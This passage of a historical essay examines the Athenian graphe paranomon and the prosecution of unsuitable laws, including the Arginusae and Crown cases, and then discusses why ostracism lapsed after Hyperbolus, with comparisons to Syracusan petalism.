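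The later date is more likely, though the lack of earlier known cases is weaker evidence than it looks. Hardly any Athenian court speeches survive from before the 420s, so we would not expect to hear of a case from the 450s. The lack of cases from the 420s is stronger evidence. By 411 the procedure was important enough for the oligarchs to remove it first. The first known case also came close to the last ostracism, and some historians connect the two.

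The early prosecutions must have been less precise than those of the fourth century, because before 403 a prosecutor had no separate body of higher rules to appeal to. When Euryptolemus challenged the plan to try the generals of Arginusae together in 406, he cited a decree and a law as equally good alternatives, at least in the historian Xenophon's version of his speech. Yunis notes that this argument was acceptable in 406 but would have been clumsy fifty years later.

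### The action against unsuitable laws

Once the Athenians had separated laws from decrees, they needed a way to challenge bad laws, so they created a second prosecution for proposing an unsuitable law, the *graphe nomon me epitedeion theinai*. The first known case dates from 382/1. Giannadaki thinks they modelled it on the graphe paranomon, and the two worked in much the same way. The prosecutor swore an oath that suspended the law and filed his charge with the same archons. If the prosecutor won, the court cancelled the law, and it could punish the proposer if he was still within his year of liability.

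Canevaro explains that a law was "unsuitable" if its proposer had not followed the correct procedure, or if it contradicted an existing law that he had not had repealed first. According to Harris, the proposer had to post his draft at the monument to the heroes of the ten tribes, where anyone could read it, and the secretary read it aloud at successive meetings of the Assembly. A new law had to be consistent with all the others, whereas a decree only had to avoid breaking the laws.

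The trial of Leptines' law in 355/4 shows what happened once the year was up. Leptines had abolished most exemptions from the expensive public services that rich men had to perform. Bathippus charged him in time but died, and the year ran out before anyone else took the case to court. Demosthenes, who spoke for the prosecution, told the jurors that Leptines was no longer in danger and that the argument was now only about the law.

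## Did the graphe paranomon stop dangerous proposals?

The two hardest tests of the graphe paranomon came in 411 and 406, within ten years of the first securely dated case, and it did not stop the proposals either time. The trial of the generals in 406 is better documented and shows most clearly what went wrong.

### The generals of Arginusae

In 406 an Athenian fleet beat the Spartans off the Arginusae islands, near Lesbos, but the generals failed to pick up the crews of their own wrecked ships. Xenophon, a contemporary, gives the fullest account of what followed, which Carawan examines in *The Trial of the Arginousai Generals and the Dawn of «Judicial Review»*. The generals spoke briefly in the Assembly and produced witnesses. The citizens were close to releasing them on bail when it became too dark to count hands, so they told the Council to propose a way of judging the case. Callixenus,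 a councillor, then moved that the citizens should vote at once, tribe by tribe, on all the generals together, with death as the penalty.

Euryptolemus, a relative of one of the accused, charged Callixenus with making an unlawful proposal. This should have suspended the motion until a court ruled on it. But the crowd shouted that it was outrageous to stop the people from doing what they wanted, and someone threatened to add Euryptolemus's name to the list of the accused. He withdrew the charge. Some of the presiding councillors refused to put the motion to the vote, but when the crowd threatened them too, all except Socrates gave in.

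Euryptolemus proposed separate trials under an existing decree. He won the vote, but Menecles objected on oath. The Assembly voted again and rejected the proposal, and the Athenians executed the six generals who were in the city. Hansen thinks Menecles' oath began another graphe paranomon, which would mean the procedure helped to kill the generals. But a graphe paranomon would have sent the matter to court, and in Xenophon's account the Assembly simply votes again. Carawan thinks Xenophon's wording better fits a demand for a recount.

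The Athenians soon regretted the executions and voted a formal complaint against Callixenus for deceiving them. The complaint probably covered the threat to Euryptolemus, which the presiding councillors seem to have considered the worst illegality that day. The graphe paranomon could have saved the generals only if Euryptolemus had kept up his charge, but the crowd he was trying to restrain frightened him into dropping it.

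### Switching it off

In 411 the oligarchs removed the graphe paranomon before they made their main proposals. Thucydides says that their committee allowed any citizen to propose whatever he liked and set heavy penalties for prosecuting him. According to Aristotle, anyone who tried to prosecute a proposer faced arrest and death. After the Assembly passed this measure, the oligarchs introduced the motions that ended the democracy. Thucydides adds that conspirators had already murdered several opponents, so a prosecutor would have needed great courage even without the new penalties.

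The oligarchs evidently thought the graphe paranomon could obstruct them, since a single oath would have delayed their plans until a jury of ordinary citizens had heard the case. But nobody is known to have taken that oath before the oligarchs removed the procedure. Carawan also notes that nobody seems to have protested that the graphe paranomon was itself a defence of the constitution. When the Athenians wanted to restrain the Assembly after the disaster in Sicily, they appointed a board of senior advisers rather than relying on volunteers to prosecute bad motions.

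There is no clear evidence that anyone suspended the procedure in 404. The oligarchs may not have needed to, because a citizen who challenged Dracontides' motion would have been defying Lysander. A speech preserved among those of Demosthenes equates abolishing the graphe paranomon with abolishing the democracy, but this could easily reflect the memory of 411.

The reforms of 403 barred decrees from overriding laws, so the Assembly could no longer lawfully suspend the graphe paranomon by a simple vote. But somebody would still have had to challenge an unlawful suspension, most obviously through an impeachment or another graphe paranomon. The Athenians never had to find out whether this would work, because no vote of the Assembly overthrew the democracy again before a Macedonian army ended it in 322.

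### Thirty-five cases

Historians know of 35 prosecutions between 403 and 322. *Making direct democracy work* (Lyttkens, Tridimas and Lindgren, 2018) uses Hansen's figures to compare these prosecutions with the 666 decrees of known content from about the same period.

| Subject | Decrees | Prosecutions |
|---|---|---|
| Honours and citizenship | 362 (54%) | 18 (51%) |
| War and foreign policy | 192 (29%) | 4 (11%) |
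| Religion and festivals | 35 (5%) | 0 |
| Finance and public works | 17 (3%) | 5 (14%) |
| Other | 60 (9%) | 8 (23%) |
| Total | 666 | 35 |

The Assembly's most dangerous decisions were usually about war, yet only four of the known prosecutions concerned war or foreign policy. If prosecutors had picked decrees at random, about ten would have. One likely reason is that going to war, however foolish, seldom broke a law, so a prosecutor who thought an expedition would ruin the city often had no legal argument against it.

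The two columns are not strictly comparable, because about 70 per cent of the decrees come from inscriptions, while nearly all the prosecutions come from literature. A man whom the Assembly had honoured had good reason to have the decree inscribed on stone, perhaps at his own expense. The later Greek scholars who copied the orators' speeches may have preferred clashes between famous men to arguments about taxes. Both biases favour honorary decrees, so the true share of policy cases may have been higher.

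Hansen thought the courts might have judged a graphe paranomon about once a month. He argued that 35 cases is a large number given how little evidence survives, and that most political leaders must have defended a proposal in court at least once. Lyttkens and colleagues accept the estimate and put the total at around 800, which fits ten civic months a year for 81 years. The courts sat on 175 to 225 days a year, so they could have handled this many cases. But Hansen says only that there is "nothing against supposing" such a rate, which is much weaker than having evidence for it.

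Hansen also estimates that the Assembly passed some 30,000 decrees in this period. If both guesses are right, there was about one trial for every 37 decrees. A man could expect most of his decrees to go unchallenged, but if he proposed them regularly, he would probably end up in court.

### Aeschines against Ctesiphon

The best-documented case concerned a gold crown for Demosthenes. In 337, a year after Philip's victory at Chaeronea, Demosthenes' tribe elected him as one of the commissioners for repairing Athens' walls. He received ten talents of public money and added 10,000 drachmas of his own. According to Harris, Ctesiphon then proposed that the city crown him and announce the honour in the theatre of Dionysus. The motion praised him for his gift and for "constantly speaking and doing what is best for the Athenian people".

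In 336, Aeschines blocked the proposal to crown his old enemy Demosthenes, before the Assembly could vote on it. He called it unlawful, untrue and harmful to the city. His main legal argument was that a law prohibited crowns for officials who had not passed their audit, and Demosthenes still had to submit accounts for the walls and the festival fund. He also argued that the theatre was the wrong place to announce the crown.

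Demosthenes, speaking in Ctesiphon's defence, replied that the city was honouring him for a gift, and that nobody had to submit accounts for his own money. He cited earlier decrees that had crowned serving officials for the same reason. Harris thinks Demosthenes was right about the law, because several inscriptions record honours of this kind. Without those inscriptions and Demosthenes' reply, historians might well have accepted Aeschines' version of the law as standard.

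But much of the argument was about whether Demosthenes had given the city good advice. He had urged the Athenians to fight Philip, and they had lost. Aeschines accused him of taking Persian gold, and Demosthenes defended his whole career.

The trial took place in 330, six years after the charge. Carawan has suggested elsewhere that the Council revived the old proposal and so forced Aeschines to act. Harris replies that Aeschines, as prosecutor, controlled the timing and was waiting for a good moment. By 330 Alexander had defeated the Persian king at Gaugamela and a Spartan revolt against Macedon had failed, so opposition to Macedon looked hopeless. Harris's explanation seems better, since Demosthenes complained that Aeschines had suddenly emerged from his silence like a gust of wind.

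Aeschines won less than a fifth of the votes. According to an ancient biography, he left for Rhodes to avoid paying the fine. The biography gets the date of the charge wrong, so it may also be unreliable about his motive. If Harris is right about the penalty, Aeschines had also lost the right to bring public prosecutions, which would have ended much of his career in Athens anyway.

Hyperides had already proposed honours for Demosthenes shortly before Chaeronea, and Diondas held them up for about four years before he too failed to win a fifth of the votes. In both cases one man with very little support in court delayed a decree for years. This mattered little for a crown, but the same delay to an order for warships could have been disastrous, even if the challenger lost.

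The Crown case also came far too late to prevent any harm. If Demosthenes' policy was a mistake, it needed to be stopped before Chaeronea, but by 330 the jurors could only decide whether to honor him for it.

### A second look, or a weapon?

The simplest defence of the procedure is that it gave the Athenians time to think again. They had spared most of the people of Mytilene only because a second debate happened to come in time. Hansen lists several reasons to expect better decisions from a court than from the Assembly: the jurors were older, they spent hours on one question, both speakers had time to prepare, and officials counted the votes instead of estimating them by eye.

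Lyttkens and colleagues add that a challenged decree needed a majority in both the Assembly and the court, which made sudden changes of policy less likely. This could protect the rich from a ruinous tax, for example, and so give them less reason to plot against the democracy. But requiring two majorities also makes necessary measures harder to pass, and the safeguard worked only if somebody prosecuted. The Arginusae decree was the kind of hasty vote that called for a second look, but the court never reviewed it.

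Heftner (2012), in *Rechts- und Verfassungsinstrumente als Mittel der Konfliktbewältigung in der athenischen Demokratie*, credits the procedure with a different benefit, that of moving quarrels over the legitimacy of decrees into a court, where they were less likely to turn violent. He also thinks that fourth-century politicians often used it simply to attack each other, and that the Athenians accepted this misuse. The French historian Paul Cloché concluded in 1936 that the procedure had done the democracy more harm than good.

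Rivalry was common in these trials, but it could lead prosecutors to enforce good laws. When Androtion proposed a crown for the Council in which he had served, his personal enemies prosecuted him. They cited a law that prohibited this honour if the Council had failed to build its warships, which it had. The law was sensible because Athens depended on its fleet. Athens had no public prosecutor to enforce it, and the prosecutors' grudges gave them a reason to do so.

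Rivalry was less useful against a dangerous proposal, because it made prosecution depend on which leaders were quarrelling. If all the leaders supported a reckless decree, none of them had a reason to challenge it.

### A test of support

Lyttkens and colleagues argue that politicians also learned from these trials how popular they were. They use this to explain why so many prosecutions attacked honorary decrees, which affected most citizens very little. In their view, jurors who did not care whether someone received a crown would vote for the politician they preferred, so the result showed how much support each man had.

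Their model has two politicians, A and B, and every man on the year's panel of 6,000 supports one or the other. A court is a random sample of 501 men from the panel, and A wins with 251 votes or more. If 51 per cent of the panel, or 3,060 men, support him, his chance of winning is

*P* = Σ C(3060, *k*) × C(2940, 501 − *k*) / C(6000, 501)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* men from *n*, and the sum runs over every winning number of votes *k* from 251 to 501. The result is 0.68. Further values show how quickly the uncertainty disappears:

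| A's support in the panel | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 40% | about 1 in 900,000 |
| 45% | about 1% |
| 51% | 68% |
| 55% | about 99% |
| 60% | almost certain |

A politician's share of the votes in one trial would usually be within about four percentage points of his support in the whole panel, so the trial worked like an opinion poll. A politician who knew he had a majority could threaten to challenge any decree his rival proposed. He ran almost no risk of the penalty for failing to win a fifth of the votes, and neither did a rival with 40 per cent support. Lyttkens and colleagues think this made politics more predictable, though they do not claim that anybody designed the procedure for this purpose.

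The mathematics is sound, but it rests on doubtful assumptions. Jurors were not a random sample of the panel, because they served only on the days they chose to turn up. The article quotes A. H. M. Jones's suggestion that politicians got their supporters to enrol and then turn out in force for an important trial. If they did, a minor trial was a poor guide to a later, important one.

The Crown case is also hard to reconcile with the model. Aeschines won less than a fifth of the votes, which was unlikely unless less than about a quarter of the panel supported him. If trials kept politicians well informed, he should have known this and not gone to trial. Either he had very poor information after decades in politics, or many jurors who did not usually support Demosthenes judged this case on its merits. The honours in these trials were also not always trivial to the jurors, since a crown for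 Demosthenes meant approving of the war with Philip.

Hansen's simpler description seems better. He calls an honorary decree a sort of vote of confidence by the Assembly, which the court could turn into a vote of censure. This accounts for the attacks on honorary decrees without assuming that jurors were indifferent to them. There were also many such decrees, because the city relied on rich men to pay for warships and festivals and offered them more honours as they became less willing.

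### Was it judicial review?

Judicial review is a court's power to cancel an act of government because it conflicts with a higher law. Comparing it with the graphe paranomon became popular in the United States in the 1890s. European lawyers had found it absurd that a court could overrule the supreme legislative body, and the American scholar T. D. Goodell used the Athenian example to defend the Supreme Court's power.

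Carawan thinks this comparison has misled historians about how the procedure began, because courts had no higher law to protect before 403. In both the case of 415 and the Arginusae case, the target was a councillor who had overstepped his role, so Carawan suggests that the original offence was abuse of power against a particular victim. He adds that if the Athenians had already seen the procedure as a restraint on the people, Euryptolemus would surely have said so when the crowd shouted at him. This last point is weak, since the crowd had just threatened Euryptolemus with a capital trial and he had good reason not to tell it that its power was limited. The rest of the argument is persuasive, but it depends on very few cases.

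After 403 the comparison with judicial review fits much better. Canevaro argues that the Athenians now designed the procedure for that purpose, because they ranked laws above decrees and had a court enforce the ranking. He compares them with Odysseus, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged to be freed. Melissa Schwartzberg, a political theorist, argues that punishing people who made illegal proposals made the existing laws more credible. In the fifth century any meeting could change any rule by a simple majority, so nobody could rely on a rule lasting.

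Lanni takes the narrower view that the trials mainly protected basic democratic rules. This may describe where the procedure was most valuable, but not everything the courts did, since a prosecutor could also use a minor rule about crowns. Sundahl first concluded that Athenian laws were too vague for the courts to restrain the people much. He later decided that this vagueness helped the laws keep up with the times while still restraining the people slightly.

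In the fourth century, a court was supposed to compare a decree with the laws and cancel it if they conflicted, and "judicial review" is a reasonable term for that task alone. The term is misleading if it suggests a modern constitutional court, because the jurors had no legal training, did not have to follow earlier verdicts, and could let a plainly unlawful decree stand, as they did in Hyperides' case.

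Historians disagree about whether this put the courts above the Assembly. Cartledge objects to the modern comparison because the people sat in both bodies and Athens had no separation of powers. Daniela Cammack goes further and argues that the courts represented the people's rule better than the Assembly did, because their members were ordinary citizens and not political leaders. But Hansen estimates that the age limit excluded about a third of citizens from juries, so a court was not simply a smaller Assembly.

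Low pay may have widened the difference between juries and the Assembly. Lyttkens, Tridimas and Lindgren argued in the working paper *Making Direct Democracy Work* (2017) that the better-off had more influence in the courts. Late in the fourth century, jurors still earned half a drachma a day, while an Assembly meeting paid two or three times as much and a day's work up to five times as much. A man who turned up for jury service might also have only a one in three chance of being selected. The published article is more cautious and relies mainly on the difference in age, perhaps because low pay would also have attracted old and disabled men who could not earn more elsewhere.

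The court's decision was final in any single case, so in that sense it ranked above the Assembly. But it could not propose a decree, open a case itself or stop the Assembly from trying again with a different motion. Some Athenians also continued to resent this check on the Assembly. The speech that defends Apollodorus' decree on the war fund says Apollodorus believed the people should be free to do what they wanted with their own property, which is close to what the crowd had shouted in 406.

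### Proposals nobody made

The risk of prosecution probably made people more careful about what they proposed, but it may also have discouraged useful proposals. The Assembly certainly kept passing decrees. If it passed 30,000 in 82 years, it averaged about nine per meeting. Some politicians seem to have treated prosecution as a normal part of the job. Aeschines told the jury in the Crown case that Aristophon, a leader of the previous generation, used to boast of 75 acquittals. The number is suspiciously high, but Aristophon evidently expected people to admire it.

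The graphe paranomon could have a more serious effect on particular subjects. Demosthenes had avoided proposing that the surplus go to the war against Philip. When Apollodorus took the risk, a court cancelled his decree. Philip captured Olynthus in 348. The extra money might not have saved the city, but the graphe paranomon had blocked a response to a danger that turned out to be real.

Ordinary citizens probably had more to fear from the graphe paranomon than the leaders did. Hansen thinks no more than about twenty men were regularly active as politicians at any one time, and many of them were rich, practised speakers with friends who would support them in court. He also believes other citizens occasionally found the courage to speak. Such a man might have to face an experienced opponent in front of 501 jurors, and a large fine could mean losing his political rights for years. Nobody knows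 how many good ideas Athens lost this way, because motions that were never made left no record.

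## Why did ostracism lapse after Hyperbolus?

### The last ostracism

By about 416 the two strongest politicians in Athens were Nicias and Alcibiades. Nicias was a rich, cautious general who had helped to negotiate a peace with Sparta in 421. Alcibiades was much younger and wanted to fight. The Athenians had ostracised his grandfather, also called Alcibiades, about 460. In *Life of Nicias*, Plutarch describes the quarrel between Nicias and Alcibiades as a struggle between older men who wanted peace and young men who wanted war. He says people envied Nicias' money and found him unsociable, while they hated Alcibiades' way of life and feared his boldness.

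Hyperbolus, a popular speaker, stirred up the people against both Nicias and Alcibiades. According to Plutarch, he thought himself too disreputable to be at risk in an ostracism, and he hoped to compete with whichever rival was left. The two men realised what he was doing, met in secret and combined their followings against him, and Hyperbolus had to leave Athens instead.

Plutarch's *Life of Alcibiades* gives a slightly different account, in which Hyperbolus persuades the people to hold the vote and Alcibiades takes the initiative. The men at risk are Alcibiades, Nicias and Phaeax, a well-born politician. Some writers thought that Alcibiades had made his deal with Phaeax, and Theophrastus said that Phaeax, not Nicias, was Alcibiades' opponent. Beneker (2004), in *The Theory and Practice of Ostracism in Plutarch's Lives*, notes that Plutarch also describes the vote briefly in his life of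 Aristides. Plutarch's accounts do not confirm each other, because they are all by the same author.

Thucydides is the only contemporary historian to mention the ostracism, and he does so in passing. In *History of the Peloponnesian War*, he reports that oligarchic conspirators murdered Hyperbolus on Samos in 411. He adds that the Athenians had ostracised him because he was "a rascal and a disgrace to the city", not because they feared his influence. He does not mention a secret deal, and on a plain reading of the passage, the voters ostracised Hyperbolus because they disliked him.

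The story of the deal therefore depends on later writers. The earliest we can name is Theophrastus, who wrote about a century after the event. The story is still plausible, because it explains how a man nobody thought was dangerous received the most votes. But Plutarch's sources disagreed about who made the deal, so the details are uncertain.

The date is uncertain too. Historians used to prefer 417, counting back six years from Hyperbolus' murder. In 1949 A. G. Woodhead restored his name on a damaged inscription as the proposer of an amendment. If Woodhead was right, Hyperbolus was still active in Athens too late to have been ostracized in 417. The vote cannot be later than 415, because Nicias and Alcibiades both sailed for Sicily that summer. Heftner prefers 416, while P. J. Rhodes thinks 415 slightly more likely.

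### Was Hyperbolus a minor figure?

Plutarch says every comic poet made fun of Hyperbolus. One of them, Plato (not the philosopher), joked that Hyperbolus had suffered a fate worthy of the men of old, but too good for him and his brands. The brands imply that he had been a slave, which is probably slander, since ostraka give his father's name as Antiphanes, an ordinary Greek name.

The amount of mockery suggests that Hyperbolus was important. Aristophanes refers to him in seven surviving plays, written between 425 and 405, and the comic poets Plato and Eupolis each wrote a whole play about him, so audiences almost certainly knew who he was. He also seems to have served on the Council, and he may have paid for and commanded a warship, a duty of rich men.

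Węcowski treats Hyperbolus as an outsider who broke the rules that the leading politicians followed. The reviewer in Bryn Mawr Classical Review objects that this accepts the caricature of Hyperbolus too readily, and cites a passage in Aristophanes' *Peace* which implies that he was himself a leading politician. The objection seems right. Hyperbolus was probably less powerful than Nicias or Alcibiades, but so was Damon, whom the Athenians had probably ostracised for advising Pericles.

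The conspirators who murdered Hyperbolus on Samos may have chosen him because he was a well-known democrat, which would mean he still mattered after several years in exile. Or they may have chosen him because an exile had few friends to avenge him.

### How two rivals could redirect the vote

An invented example shows how the deal could have worked. Suppose 7,000 citizens are going to vote. Nicias' 2,600 followers intend to name Alcibiades, Alcibiades' 2,400 followers intend to name Nicias, and the other 2,000 will name various other people. The two leaders ask their followers to name Hyperbolus instead.

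| Name on the ballot | Without the deal | With the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Alcibiades | 2,600 | 0 |
| Nicias | 2,400 | 0 |
| Hyperbolus | 0 | 5,000 |
| Various others | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The deal sends Hyperbolus into exile instead of Alcibiades, although nobody had planned to vote against Hyperbolus. It can work even if most followers ignore it. If the same share *s* of each following obeys, Hyperbolus receives 5,000*s* votes and Alcibiades still receives 2,600(1 − *s*), so Hyperbolus has more once *s* exceeds 2,600/7,600, or about 34 per cent.

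The deal also requires trust, because the ballots were secret. If Nicias' followers break their promise while Alcibiades' followers keep theirs, Alcibiades has 2,600 votes against him and Hyperbolus only 2,400, so Alcibiades is ostracized. If only Alcibiades' followers cheat, Hyperbolus has 2,600 votes against him and Nicias 2,400, so Hyperbolus is still ostracized. In this example, only Nicias could gain by cheating. But real leaders did not know the numbers in advance. If 201 of the uncommitted voters turned against Nicias, he would be exiled instead, so he too had good reason to prefer the safety of the deal.

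If Plutarch is right about the minimum turnout, the two leaders could instead have cancelled the vote by keeping 1,001 of their 5,000 followers at home. This would have been easier to arrange, but Hyperbolus would have remained in Athens and could have tried again the next winter.

The trick works best when the rivals are evenly matched. If 3,500 voters had meant to name Alcibiades and only 1,500 Nicias, Nicias would have had little reason to negotiate. This may explain why nobody is known to have done it before. Heftner argues that earlier ostracisms mostly confirmed a decision the Athenians had already made. They must have started building Themistocles' fleet well before they exiled Aristides in 482, because it would have taken more than two years to build, equip and train. Ephialtes had already passed his reform when Cimon was exiled, and Pericles was already becoming dominant before Thucydides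 son of Melesias left.

Heftner thinks it was no coincidence that ostracism failed in 416, when it had its best chance of settling a dispute. It may have failed because the even split between the rivals, which made a decision more valuable to the city, also gave both of them a reason to avoid one.

### The expedition to Sicily

In the spring of 415 the Assembly voted to send a fleet to Sicily, officially to help the allied city of Segesta. Alcibiades supported the expedition and Nicias opposed it. Nicias tried to discourage the citizens by telling them how large a force they would need, and they responded by voting for the larger force. They gave the command to both men and a third general, Lamachus.

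The Athenians soon recalled Alcibiades to stand trial for profaning the Mysteries, and he fled to Sparta, where he advised the Spartans on how to defeat Athens. Nicias was left leading a campaign he had never wanted. In 413 the Syracusans and their allies destroyed the Athenian force and executed Nicias.

Plutarch thought that Nicias would have done better to let the ostracism go ahead. Nicias would then either have lived safely in Athens without his rival or gone into exile with his reputation as a general intact.

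Heftner also argues that removing either leader could have given Athenian foreign policy a clear direction, while removing Hyperbolus did not settle the argument. The Athenians sent the expedition out under both its main supporter and its main opponent, which supports this view.

A normal ostracism might not have prevented the disaster. Exiling Alcibiades might have stopped the expedition, but the idea was popular and someone else could have proposed it. If the Athenians had exiled Nicias instead, they would probably have sailed with the sixty ships they first approved, and might have lost less.

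The strength of the charge that ostracism failed to prevent the Sicilian expedition also depends on when the ostracism took place. Segesta's envoys asked for help in the winter of 416/15, so voters in the spring of 417 or 416 could not have been thinking about the expedition. If the ostracism took place in 415, the decision on Sicily came at about the same time, and the charge is much stronger.

### A law that nobody repealed

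The Athenians never abolished ostracism, although they had a good opportunity when they revised their laws between 410 and 399. The question of whether to hold an ostracism was still on the Assembly's agenda each year when Aristotle wrote, even though the Assembly had by then refused nearly ninety times. Salamanca thinks it probably stayed there until late in the fourth century.

The first few refusals need no special explanation, because ostracism was already rare. Some twenty-five years separate the exile of Thucydides son of Melesias from that of Hyperbolus, with perhaps one or two cases in between. But ninety years without an ostracism is too long to be an accident. At the earlier rate of about one every thirteen years, the chance of none in ninety years is about one in a thousand, and even at one every twenty-five years it is about one in forty. An explanation of what changed should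 also account for why the Athenians kept the law.

### Disgust and distrust

Plutarch says that Hyperbolus's ostracism amused the people at first and annoyed them later. They felt they had degraded the practice by using it on such a man, and had honoured him by treating him like Aristides. The comic poet's joke shows that at least one Athenian of the time thought something similar, but it is weak evidence that thousands of voters felt ashamed.

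Embarrassment could explain why the Assembly refused to hold an ostracism for only the first few years, because most citizens in 380 had been children or not yet born when Hyperbolus was exiled. Citizens who cared about the dignity of ostracism could also have restored it by exiling somebody distinguished.

Distrust of ostracism would have lasted longer. Heftner suggests that most citizens came to doubt whether it was practical. He points out that Aristotle, who saw some justification for it, also complained that people used it for factional ends. A citizen who voted in January to hold an ostracism could not know which leaders would make a deal before the ballots were cast. Such deals would remain possible as long as politicians had followers who listened to them.

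But the Athenians already knew that politicians organised for these votes. Somebody had prepared a large set of ballots against Themistocles in the first half of the fifth century, and ostracism survived. In Hyperbolus' case the intended victims worked together, which seems to have been new. The Athenians could also have tried to fix the problem, for instance by shortening the interval between the two votes. In the fourth century they took great trouble to stop anyone from packing a jury. They apparently made no such effort for ostracism, which suggests they no longer needed it very much.

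### Did the courts take over?

Hansen and several other historians think the graphe paranomon replaced ostracism. Lyttkens and colleagues date the change to around 415, the year of the first securely dated prosecution. Heftner agrees that the courts took over much of ostracism's role, but he doubts that anyone planned the change, because he thinks the graphe paranomon was already some decades old. He thinks the Athenians gradually found that a trial could achieve many of the same results with less effort and more precision. Rhodes likewise thinks they abandoned ostracism because it was too imprecise.

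The courts were more attractive to an ambitious politician. He could be ostracized himself if he pushed for an ostracism, whereas prosecuting a rival let him choose the target at little risk. He also needed only 501 jurors instead of 6,000 voters, and he did not have to wait for the winter. Lyttkens and colleagues quote the historian Headlam, who wrote in 1891 that the passions modern people express at elections had no outlet in Athens except the courts.

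The main objection is that a graphe paranomon usually ended in a fine for a man who stayed in Athens, while ostracism removed him from the city. A powerful politician who paid others to propose his decrees had little to fear from a graphe paranomon, but the voters could still ostracise him. Unlike a prosecution, ostracism did not require him to have broken a law.

This is a strong argument against a direct replacement. It is weaker against the broader claim that the courts as a whole took over, because politicians could also use impeachments and audits to ruin a rival. A trial could sometimes have much the same result as an ostracism. Heftner compares the Crown case of 330 to earlier ostracisms because it settled a long contest between two leaders and the loser probably left Athens.

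The timing also fits imperfectly, since most of the known prosecutions under the graphe paranomon come from after 403, and the oligarchs suspended the procedure in 411. The courts therefore explain the disuse of ostracism in the fourth century better than in the first ten years after Hyperbolus.

### New dangers, fewer voters, or a stronger democracy

After 415 the main threat to the democracy came from oligarchic groups. Ostracism could remove only one man a year, so it was of little use against the hundreds of people involved in the coup of 411. In 410 the restored democracy passed a harsher measure, a decree that required all Athenians to swear to kill anyone who overthrew the democracy or held office after its fall. Heftner quotes the decree in full.

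This helps to explain why the Athenians did not return to ostracism after the coups. They still feared tyranny, but they prepared for it differently. The oath of 410 also covered anyone who tried to become a tyrant, and a law of 336 again promised that whoever killed such a man would be free of guilt.

Another theory is that Athens had too few men left to reach 6,000 votes. The plague of the 420s and the defeat in Sicily killed many thousands of citizens, and many others were away with the fleet. In 411 the envoys of the Four Hundred claimed that military service had always kept attendance at the Assembly below 5,000, but they had a motive to say this, because they were defending a plan to limit political rights to 5,000 men.

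A shortage of voters could have mattered in the last years of the war, but it does not explain why ostracism went unused in the fourth century. The Assembly then needed 6,000 votes to confirm a grant of citizenship, and it confirmed many. If turnout had been the problem, we might also expect to hear of an ostrakophoria that failed because too few people came. If Węcowski is right that there was no minimum turnout, this explanation fails.

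George Grote, the nineteenth-century historian of Greece, thought that the democracy had outgrown ostracism. In his view, a new constitution needed protection from ambitious men only until leaders and citizens had learned to respect its rules. It is hard to believe that they had learned this by 415, when two coups were still to come. The explanation is more plausible after 403, when the democrats kept to an amnesty with their former enemies. Even then, politicians still sought ruinous fines against each other in court, so they had not become noticeably more tolerant of their rivals.

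### Did the threat still work?

Węcowski thinks the unused threat of ostracism restrained politicians in the fourth century, as he believes it had before the 480s. According to Bryn Mawr Classical Review, he calls ostracism in this period a "constitutional fossil", but one that still served its purpose. His theory explains why the Athenians kept the law, which most other theories do not. Heftner also allows that they may have kept it partly as a deterrent, or for its symbolic value.

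Hyperbolus's fate may even have made politicians more careful, since he had called for an ostracism and become its victim. In the prisoner's dilemma model, his exile would have lowered every leader's estimate of the chance that someone who called for an ostracism alone would avoid exile.

But this would have discouraged leaders from calling for an ostracism, not necessarily from becoming too powerful. If everyone knew that nobody would dare to call for one, a man with too much influence had less to fear. A threat also becomes less convincing when nobody alive has seen it carried out. Fourth-century orators sometimes recalled famous ostracisms, but no surviving speech is known to threaten a living rival with one. Since these speeches are full of threats, the absence counts against Węcowski, though not decisively.

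### Telling the explanations apart

No description survives of any of the Assembly's yearly votes in the fourth century on whether to hold an ostracism, or of a failed attempt to repeal the law. A description of a vote would help most in explaining why ostracism lapsed. If the Assembly sometimes came close to voting yes, the threat was still real, but if the citizens refused every year without discussion, the vote had probably become a formality. A failed repeal would also be useful evidence, because its supporters and opponents would have had to say what they thought ostracism was for.

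Some of the explanations fit together. Distrust of ostracism gave politicians a reason to look for another weapon, and the courts provided a safer one. Disgust may have added to the distrust in the first few years, and after 411 the oligarchs were a more urgent worry for the Athenians. Others conflict. If the democracy had outgrown the need for ostracism, the threat of it cannot also have been what kept leaders under control.

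The combination of distrust and the courts seems the most likely explanation. It accounts for both voters and politicians losing interest, and it does not depend on the Athenians remembering one embarrassing vote for ninety years. It also fits the survival of the law. The Assembly needed only a few minutes a year to refuse an ostracism, whereas anyone who proposed repealing the law after 403 would have risked prosecution for proposing an unsuitable law, and his enemies could have accused him of taking a power away from the people.

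### Petalism at Syracuse

The Syracusans did repeal their version of ostracism. Diodorus, writing in the first century BC, says they introduced it after Tyndarides gathered a bodyguard from among the poor and tried to make himself tyrant in about 454. A court condemned him to death. When his supporters tried to rescue him, other citizens killed them along with him.

Under the new law, each voter wrote the name of the most powerful citizen on an olive leaf, and the man with the most votes went into exile for five years. The procedure was called petalism, from *petalon*, the Greek for "leaf". According to Diodorus, the Syracusans exiled so many of their leading men that the other respectable citizens withdrew from politics and devoted themselves to private luxury. Worse men took over public business, factional conflict increased, and the Syracusans soon abolished the law.

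How often a city used such a vote could have greatly affected how many men were willing to pursue a political career. Suppose a city has ten leading men, all equally at risk, and replaces each one it exiles. If it exiles one every year, each has about a 41 per cent chance of exile within five years. If it exiles one every thirteen years, as Athens did after the 480s, the chance is about 4 per cent. Many men would accept a 4 per cent risk for the sake of a political career, but fewer would accept 41 per cent.

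Nobody knows how often the Syracusans voted. Diodorus wrote four centuries later and sympathised with the respectable citizens, who had an interest in blaming the law for the city's troubles. His account is still a useful comparison, because there is no sign that able men left Athenian politics for fear of ostracism. Athens exiled five men in the 480s, almost as quickly as in the example, yet Themistocles, Aristides and Cimon all sought power in the years that followed. One possible reason is that the Athenians first decided each year whether to hold an ostracism, a safeguard that Diodorus does not mention at Syracuse.

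## Can expelling a citizen who has broken no law be justified?

A defender of ostracism might argue as follows:

1. Citizens who govern themselves as equals may do what is necessary to remain self-governing.
2. One man can become powerful enough to end their self-government without breaking any law on the way.
3. Once he makes his attempt it may be too late to stop him, so they have to act earlier.
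4. Voters can recognise such a man often enough for the city to trust their choice.
5. Ten years of exile removes the danger, and nothing milder would.

The conclusion is that citizens may exile a man who has done nothing wrong. The career of Peisistratus supports the claims about power and timing. The other claims are more doubtful. Most of the debate has been about how far a city may go to protect itself and whether voters chose the right men.

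### Aristotle on equals and superiors

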